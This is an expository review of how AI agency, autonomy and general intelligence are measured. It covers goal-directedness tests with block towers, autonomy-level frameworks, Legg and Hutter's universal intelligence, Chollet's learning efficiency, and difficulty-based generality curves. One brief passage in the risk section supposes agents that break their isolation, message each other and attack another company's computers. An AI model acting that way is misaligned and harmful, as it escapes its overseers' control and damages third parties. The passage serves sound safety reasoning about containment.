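Nobody can directly observe how a model would perform if it made full use of its skills, so the researchers estimated this from separate tests of each skill. In the tower task, blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall and every measurement contained random error, but models could measure as often as they liked. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

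In a second task, models were given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third, they also had to build the towers, while the program changed 20% of their actions at random and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks, from three to five.

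No model was fully goal-directed across all the tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

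Goal-directedness did not clearly rise with capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but they were no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. However, the newest Claude and Gemini models tested came closest to full goal-directedness, so a rise over time is still possible. The study excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these models often invented the environment's replies.

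Another possible explanation for the low scores is that models get worse as the conversation gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. A harder problem is that a model might have the separate skills but not know how to combine them. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though most tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement considered might not be the best.

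This measure excludes capability by design, so it is a poor guide to progress. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and a thermostat that makes full use of its sensor and switch presumably would too. Measures that include capability can fail to separate it from goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues point out that much earlier work treated goal-directedness as success at a task, but a score for task success is a capability score.

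### Rating schemes

Most people who call an AI system "agentic" are judging rather than calculating. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the definitions in use and found that systems count as more agentic if they pursue complex goals in complex environments, need less supervision, or use techniques such as planning and using other software. Developers can add such techniques without improving the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the best of the elaborate agent designs was not significantly more accurate than a simple method that called the model again, with slightly more randomness, whenever its program failed a test. One of the elaborate designs cost over 50 times as much as the simple method.

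*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates AI systems separately on autonomy, efficacy (their effect on the world), goal complexity and generality, producing a profile rather than a single score. It uses five levels for generality and adapts its autonomy levels from those for self-driving cars, starting with a system that can act only as its user dictates. Combining the ratings into one number would require deciding how many levels of autonomy are worth one level of generality.

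Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, divide agency into eight ordered dimensions, derived partly from Barandiaran and colleagues' concept of minimal agency. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, counts a system as an agent only if it has perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of weighing what matters in its situation. A thermostat would presumably fail because it lacks the last of these. Among systems that qualify, agency rises mainly with the ability to decide whether to act at all. For example, a personal assistant might notice a warning from work, a health alert and some family messages at the same moment, and have to judge which of them justifies an interruption. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests of real systems.

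*Defining AI Agents*, a compendium published by Lassiter and Bent in September 2026, is the most extensive catalogue of tests so far. It sorts them under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Two of the tests are reasonable but measure skill rather than agency. The first, a navigation test, gives a failed trip 0 and scores a successful one by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 would score 0.55, and the one that went straight to its balloon would score 1. The odds from Bayes' rule put them in the opposite order. The second, a tool-use test, awards 1 point for choosing the best tool, deducts 1 for misusing a tool and 0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

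Autonomy is easier to separate from skill, because developers can set it directly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named after the role left to the user. To show that capability need not change, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, helping someone research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

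| Level | User's role | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, while the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over |
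| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone while the user monitors it |

A less capable system can have more autonomy than a more capable one. Feng and colleagues also describe two agents with different tools and levels of supervision. One can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, while the other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. They rate the first higher on autonomy and the second higher on agency.

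*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to help companies classify their AI systems, and traces them back to a much older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The "Levels of AGI" proposal also has an autonomy axis. Such levels have a drawback as a way to track progress, because they record what developers allow systems to do. Records of the work people hand over to AI, such as laboratories' figures for AI-led research, come closer to showing what systems can be trusted to do, though they also depend on company policy.

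### The reply from risk

The main reply to the sceptics is that agency and autonomy are worth measuring even if they track progress badly. A car's speed, similarly, is a poor measure of its engineering but affects how severe a crash is. Everitt and colleagues argue that an AI system would use unsafe or unethical means to reach a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed. Many ethical rules limit how people may pursue their goals, such as the rule against making money by fraud. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies the same reasoning to autonomy by requiring stricter controls at higher levels.

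Suppose a developer tests a group of agents that are supposed to work in isolation, but the agents find a way to exchange messages and attack another company's computers. Whether or not the agents represent an advance in AI, the people trying to contain them would need to know how persistently the agents pursue their goal and what they can do without approval.

The reply is right that a quantity can matter for safety without tracking progress, but that doesn't show that the existing measures are good enough to assess safety. A rating of intended autonomy can miss the danger when agents exceed the limits their developers set. Everitt and colleagues' score covers only the goal in a model's instructions, not goals it might have picked up in training, and they have measured it only in a world of toy blocks. Danger also depends on capability, since a weak system can do little harm even if it pursues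 a bad goal single-mindedly.

Better measures would carry a risk, because developers could train models to score higher on them. MacDermott and colleagues think this would add little danger, since bad actors can already train systems to pursue harmful goals. Everitt and colleagues also expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, because developers already have many incentives to make their models more goal-directed.

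## Formal definitions of general intelligence

Formal definitions of intelligence measure success across a wide range of tasks, whereas formulas for agency measure how closely behaviour fits a goal, however easy that goal is to reach. A thermostat can therefore get a top score for agency. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence adds up success in every environment that a computer could simulate, while François Chollet's measures how efficiently a system learns.

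### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed informal definitions collected from experts into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalized this with the standard reinforcement learning set-up, in which the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one, unless the coins are biased, which a good agent would notice after enough rounds.

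An agent's universal intelligence is its expected success in all such environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

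Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can average equally over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzle shows that test designers reward simple answers, but not that success in simple environments matters more.

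Legg and Hutter worked out how some agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can do only one complex thing. An agent that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than both, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Remembering more of the past helps further, and so does planning. In a playground, for example, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide and none for climbing it. Only an agent that looks two turns ahead sees that sliding down gives 16 times the reward that resting would give on that turn. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but which no computer could run. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank,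 and they thought some learning algorithms might come close to them.

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence treats anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into actions as an agent, including a program that prints the digits of a mathematical constant. Planning and independence raise the score only if they increase reward, and Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. Universal intelligence therefore measures success rather than agency. A thermostat would do well in an environment that rewards warmth and badly in almost all others, so its total score should be low.

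The weights also mean that complex environments barely affect an agent's score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. Running a laboratory or writing commercial software presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so a system that improved only at such work would hardly raise its score.

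An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They deliberately weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world, not to solutions.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines assign them opposite complexities:

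| Environment | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375, so the specialist ranks higher. On machine 2, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist still scores 0.4375, so the generalist ranks higher, even though neither agent has changed.

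Mathematicians usually consider the choice of machine harmless, because switching changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits are negligible for a string of a trillion random digits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so a change of 2 bits multiplies a weight by 4, and a change of 10 bits multiplies it by 1,024. They acknowledged that a new machine could reorder the agents, though they expected simple machines to agree fairly well about highly intelligent ones. One possible reason is that an agent that does equally well in every environment gets the same score however the weight is distributed, although no real agent performs that evenly.

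The effect can be drastic, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved. One of their constructions has three steps:

1. Take the version of AIXI designed for some reference machine and find its first action.
2. Describe an environment that pays nothing forever after that action, and the maximum forever after any other.
3. Choose a new machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for the old mixture of environments.

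On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter used a similar construction, which penalizes any departure from a chosen policy, to show that any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing" or a thermostat's policy, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with a suitable choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has a definition of a natural machine. They report that Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the weights never settle on fixed values. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note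 that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. They don't claim the same for more limited agents, which include every system that anyone can build.

### An attempt to compute the score

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually produce it and which will run forever, and no general method can determine this. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests redefining the measure with a "speed prior", which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

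Legg and Veness used random sampling instead. If someone picks the bits of a program by tossing a coin, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that program, so the weights in the formula take care of themselves. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, works as follows:

1. Generate random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values.
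2. Discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a turn or that have no instructions for input or output.
3. Let the agent interact with each remaining program, which responds to every action with an observation and a reward between −100 and 100.
4. Run each program again with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour averages zero.
5. Average the agent's rewards across all the runs.

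The researchers tested one agent that acted at random and five that learned, using 10,000 samples for all but the slowest. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent came last, followed by one that tracked only the average reward for each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of actions, did better, and a simplified version of AIXI did best. In shorter runs, the simplified AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Giving it more time to plan raised its score. Letting it learn from a longer stretch of the past seemed to stop helping after a point, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

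The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. This is mildly reassuring, but every variant was a version of BF, the only reference machine they tried. They expected other languages to reward other skills. For example, one modelled on Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one modelled on Prolog would favour logical rules.

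The experiment shows that the test can rank simple learning algorithms sensibly, but it provides little evidence about people or modern AI models. Legg and Veness mention a related test in which people did no better than a basic form of Q-learning. They suspect this was because its environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. A test that scores people no higher than basic Q-learning misses most of what people use intelligence for. Legg and Veness think a reference machine that resembled the real world would be better calibrated, though much harder to build. Its designer would also have to decide which challenges the real world contains and how common they are.

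### Efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes that decision openly. He rejects a single scale for all possible minds and argues that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks. For now, he thinks, the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess. He also distinguishes intelligence from skill, because developers can "buy" skill at any task with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. On his definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given five things that an evaluator has to specify or measure:

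- The scope is the range of tasks, which the system should not know in advance.
- Skill is performance in new situations after practice. In Chollet's formal set-up, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which the evaluator freezes and then scores. A method for training game-playing networks is an intelligent system, while a finished network that plays one game is only a skill program.
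- Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Chollet draws on a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He wants tests to require no other knowledge. Innate strategies for learning don't count against a system, because they are part of its intelligence.
- Experience is the practice it gets.
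- Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations go beyond what the system has practised.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the formula as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. Suppose two programs both learn to solve 80% of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after 10 rounds of practice and the other after 1,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure, though both are equally skilled. The comparison would be invalid if the first program's designers had secretly built in the solution.

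An evaluator can score skill and count rounds of practice, but Chollet's formal definition measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using algorithmic information, which is based on the lengths of shortest programs. These three quantities can't be computed exactly, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity can't. Even rough estimates are difficult to make for language models, because nobody knows how much of a model's vast training text is relevant to a particular puzzle. Chollet says that AI systems with more prior knowledge than a test assumes should not take it, and on a strict reading this would disqualify most of today's leading models.

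The ARC-AGI puzzles built on Chollet's definition avoid the calculation by requiring as little acquired knowledge as possible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A character in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) has a broader doubt. He accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but not that it is all there is to intelligence.

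Legg and Hutter had already argued against making efficiency part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. But their example concerns computing resources, while Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and practice. Universal intelligence also rewards fast learning, since an agent that works out its environment sooner has more time to collect rewards. The two definitions differ more fundamentally on scope and on whether a system should get credit for what its designers built in.

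*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to living things. The first version of its formula multiplies the competence a system gains by its viability, meaning how well it keeps itself in existence, and divides by a combined measure of the data, energy, development and time required. Using the formula would require a way to convert between these quantities, such as kilowatt-hours and training examples. The viability term measures self-maintenance, which some theorists require for agency, so a system that learned quickly but relied on engineers to keep it running could get a low score.

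### The dispute over human generality

Chollet considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that it is general in any meaningful way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people evolved to do tasks that mattered for survival, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Many animals can echolocate far better than any person. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen plays well only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

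Echolocation is a better example of a lack of generality in people than chess is, because most people can barely echolocate at all. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on people's capability, whereas a lack of generality would show up even on easy tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise both formal definitions. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top, and the theorem depends on weighting all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because it applies the word "general" to a limited human range. This dispute is mostly about the word,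 and they say their own proposal is closest to Chollet's.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which a system would have if it could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They object to using human performance as the benchmark and would instead measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Speed has familiar units, but an evaluator would still have to choose the tasks and decide what level of performance counts as having learned them. They don't define "useful", but suggest economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. Learning speed also depends on what a system already knows, a problem Chollet meant to solve by accounting for priors, and a developer could shorten the learning time by buying more chips.

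Much of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues is about what kind of AI to build rather than how to measure it. They point to AlphaFold, which was designed specifically to predict protein structures, and argue that an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably predict them less well. Even if they are right, finding out how much generality reduces performance would require a way to measure generality.

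The paper also answers an objection that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, posted in December 2025, before the paper appeared. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

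Neither standard is very useful for tracking progress. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could run a program that searched through every possible solution, so it would also be general in Hassabis's sense. If generality is instead the share of all possible problems that a system can handle, every finite system scores practically zero. To compare real systems, researchers have to specify a range of tasks and a limit on resources. They can still measure how evenly an AI system performs on a list of human tasks, although Goldfeder and colleagues are right that it is circular to call people general because they do well at those tasks.

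In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) had earlier proposed almost the reverse, to stop measuring intelligence but keep measuring generality. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, without assuming any hidden trait called intelligence. The choice of distribution then matters as much as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter. If the three environments in the earlier example were equally common, the generalist would outscore the specialist by 0.5 to 0.33. If environment A came up 80% of the time, the specialist would win by 0.8 to 0.5. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that two models can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty to tell such models apart.

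## Separating generality from capability by task difficulty

Dhar and colleagues took the idea of arranging tasks by difficulty from an earlier paper. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues imagine two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, with the questions divided into six tasks of four. Agent 1 looks more general when the results are grouped by task, because it gets at least one question right in every task while agent 2 fails two tasks completely. Agent 2 looks more general when the questions are sorted by difficulty, because it reliably answers the easy ones and fails as they get harder. Agent 1 is equally erratic at every level of difficulty because it fails every question in one of the four subject areas.

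Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Their formulas calculate a single system's generality without comparing the system to others.

### Two numbers from one curve

An agent characteristic curve plots one system's success rate against task difficulty. If ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, capability is the area under the curve:

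Ψ = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ψ(*h*) d*h*

A success rate has no units, so capability has the same units as difficulty. Every level of difficulty counts equally, however many questions it contains. Adding a hundred easy questions to a test would raise a system's average score but leave its capability roughly unchanged.

Generality depends on where the area lies. The calculation weights each success by its difficulty to get a quantity *M*, uses *M* to find the "spread" *S*, and defines generality Γ as the reciprocal of the spread:

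*M* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, *M* equals Ψ²/2 and the spread is zero. Swapping some easy successes for harder ones leaves capability unchanged but increases *M*, and therefore the spread.

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 4. System A solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above that. System B solves half the tasks at every difficulty. System C fails every task up to difficulty 2 but solves every task above that.

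- For A, Ψ = 2 and *M* = 2²/2 = 2, so *S* = √(4 − 4) = 0.
- For B, Ψ = ½ × 4 = 2 and *M* = ½ × 4²/2 = 4, so *S* = √(8 − 4) = 2.
- For C, Ψ = 2 and *M* = 4²/2 − 2²/2 = 6, so *S* = √(12 − 4) = 2.83.

All three have the same capability, but A is the most general because it has no gaps below its limit. Its generality is infinite, compared with 0.5 for B and 0.35 for C.

If success only falls as tasks get harder, we can imagine that the system has a breaking point that varies from task to task. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation. System B behaves as if its breaking point were 0 on half the tasks and 4 on the other half, which gives an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this relationship for breaking points that follow a normal distribution.

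A system can improve at everything without losing generality on this measure. If its whole curve moves one unit to the right, its capability rises by 1 and its spread stays the same. Generality also makes systems predictable. For example, if two systems are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

Infinite values are awkward to average, so the researchers also use a normalised generality, γ, which runs from −1 to +1. They compare a system's squared spread with the values for a flat curve and for the least general curve possible. With difficulty from 0 to *q*, these are Ψ(*q* − Ψ) and 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ):

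γ = −√[ (*S*² − *S*²<sub>flat</sub>) / (*S*²<sub>max</sub> − *S*²<sub>flat</sub>) ]

As printed, the formula takes the square root of a negative number for any system more general than one with a flat curve. The intended range requires taking the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restoring the fraction's sign. System A then scores +1, B scores 0, and C scores −1.

The curve can't show why a system fails. System B might solve every task in half of all subjects, or it might have an even chance on each task in every subject. It would be narrow in the ordinary sense only in the first case, but its curve and generality would be the same in both. Guessing can also distort the results. On questions with four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time at every difficulty, which would add 5 units of capability on a scale from 0 to 20.

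### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formulas to a wide range of existing and new test results. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between normalised generality and capability.

| Test | Subjects | Basis for difficulty | Mean γ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Computational complexity | 0.41 | 0.32 |
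| Distorted images | People, macaques, neural networks | Image distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Mix of species among similar flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises | The same programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari-style games | AI systems, human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
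| Atari-style games | AI systems, human reference | Ranks among the players | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General video games | 23 AI systems | Ranks among the systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranks among the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The mean values don't show that game-playing programs are more general than people. The last five rows use difficulties derived from players' results, so success is likely to fall as difficulty rises. The maze test uses difficulties set in advance from features such as maze size.

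Comparisons within a test are more informative. In the letter-series test, which asks for missing letters in a pattern, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that fitted their method and failed simple ones that didn't. People were also the most general group at recognising distorted images. But in a test built from simple reinforcement-learning environments, Q-learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

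In the maze test, about 13% of people had negative normalised generality, meaning they tended to fail more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Factor analysis, which looks for hidden traits that explain differences in scores, found no dominant factor in the maze results, yet some participants were very general. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, so people who could solve harder mazes were not much more consistent than others.

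The paper also uses results from two computer chess championships, measuring the difficulty of each game by the opponent's final score. In Reykjavik in 2005, the champion, Zappa, won every game except a draw with the last-placed program, Fute, which lost all its other games. A lapse like this lowers generality because it happens on an easy task. The table leaves out these championships because the paper is inconsistent about which one had the higher average generality.

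Some psychologists believe that general intelligence shows diminishing returns. Charles Spearman proposed that the g factor, a single factor behind much of the variation in people's test scores, is stronger in less able groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reinterpreted this as a prediction that generality falls as capability rises, but found little sign of it. Most correlations between capability and generality are close to zero or positive, and the only large negative one, for irises, disappears when difficulty is measured differently.

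This result doesn't refute Spearman's law, which is about correlations between test scores within a group rather than individuals' curves. The largest positive correlation, 0.92, is also weak evidence because it comes from only eight groups and a limited range of difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design might have caused it.

The machine results are out of date because they come from image-recognition networks, game-playing agents and flower classifiers that predate today's language models. The paper's 2021 description of large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks is also out of date.

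### The case for generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues use these curves to argue that evaluators need to measure generality but don't need the common assumptions of stability and realism. Stability is the idea that some fixed set of tasks will always represent what matters. Realism is the idea that a hidden trait called intelligence explains success across tasks.

They illustrate the argument with three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for all three sports. Another tests only handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that would make a robot succeed at every sport, but the sports make incompatible demands. The story shows that someone can pursue generality without making either of the other assumptions. It doesn't show that those assumptions are false, because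 the story is set up so that no shared athletic ability would be enough.

In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues argued that tests of intelligence can mislead. They compared models' scores on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that scored higher on the puzzles didn't always rank higher with voters. The order of the models also differed across question answering, information extraction and coding. These results are evidence against choosing a chatbot by its puzzle score, but they don't show which test is at fault, because voters may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer.

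Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on more tasks gives a better estimate of average performance. Averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks give about a tenth of the error of a single task. But this holds only if the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, and benchmark designers rarely have a list to sample from.

Their version of the spread formula has a more serious problem. They say it follows Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but they define spread by how far successes lie from their average difficulty, *h̄*:

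*S*² = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

For a system that solves everything up to difficulty *a* and nothing beyond, *h̄* is *a*/2 and the new formula gives *S*² = *a*³/12, whereas the original gives zero. The new formula still ranks system A above system B, with spreads of 0.82 and 1.63. But a system that solved everything up to difficulty 4 would have a spread of 2.31, so it would count as less general than B, which fails half of the same tasks. System C would also tie with A, although C fails every easy task.

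The revised formula therefore penalises capability and can't distinguish a system that does only easy tasks from one that does only hard tasks. The argument for looking at the shape of the curve doesn't depend on the formula, so the mistake doesn't affect it. The 2021 version is the one to use for calculating generality.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single difficulty scale works for mazes, but a language model may face legal questions, chemistry problems and riddles. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate each question on 18 scales. The team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, released the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

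Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make questions hard. Atypicality is low if a model has probably seen similar questions in training. Volume is high if a question combines many small problems, such as ten simple additions that must all be correct. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

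The method has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each scale that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions at each level. In one example, a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. This might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.
2. Have a language model use the rubrics to rate every question. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.
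3. Run the system being tested on the questions and plot a characteristic curve for each scale. At each level, include only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that the ability in question is likely to be the obstacle.
4. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve and find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. This level is its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities together form its profile.

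For a steep curve, the halfway point almost equals the area underneath, so each ability is close to the 2021 definition of capability. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3.

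Comparing a system's ability profile with a question's demands can explain why the system fails. In an example from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is 4 and its ability on that scale is only 2.

The same approach can explain results that seem contradictory. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, where a typical question required levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems that required levels of around 4 or 5. It also scored slightly lower on the science test GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier version of OlymMATH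 (61.8%). GPQA required less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

Ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark's questions to vary widely in their demands on the abilities it is meant to test and to place low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Questions in MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, varied mainly in how much attention it took to find the relevant information. Those in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied mostly in the knowledge they required.

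Among the 15 models tested, larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at reasoning and at understanding other minds. In two of the model families, the gains from size were small for the largest models. All 15 date from around the start of 2025 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation.

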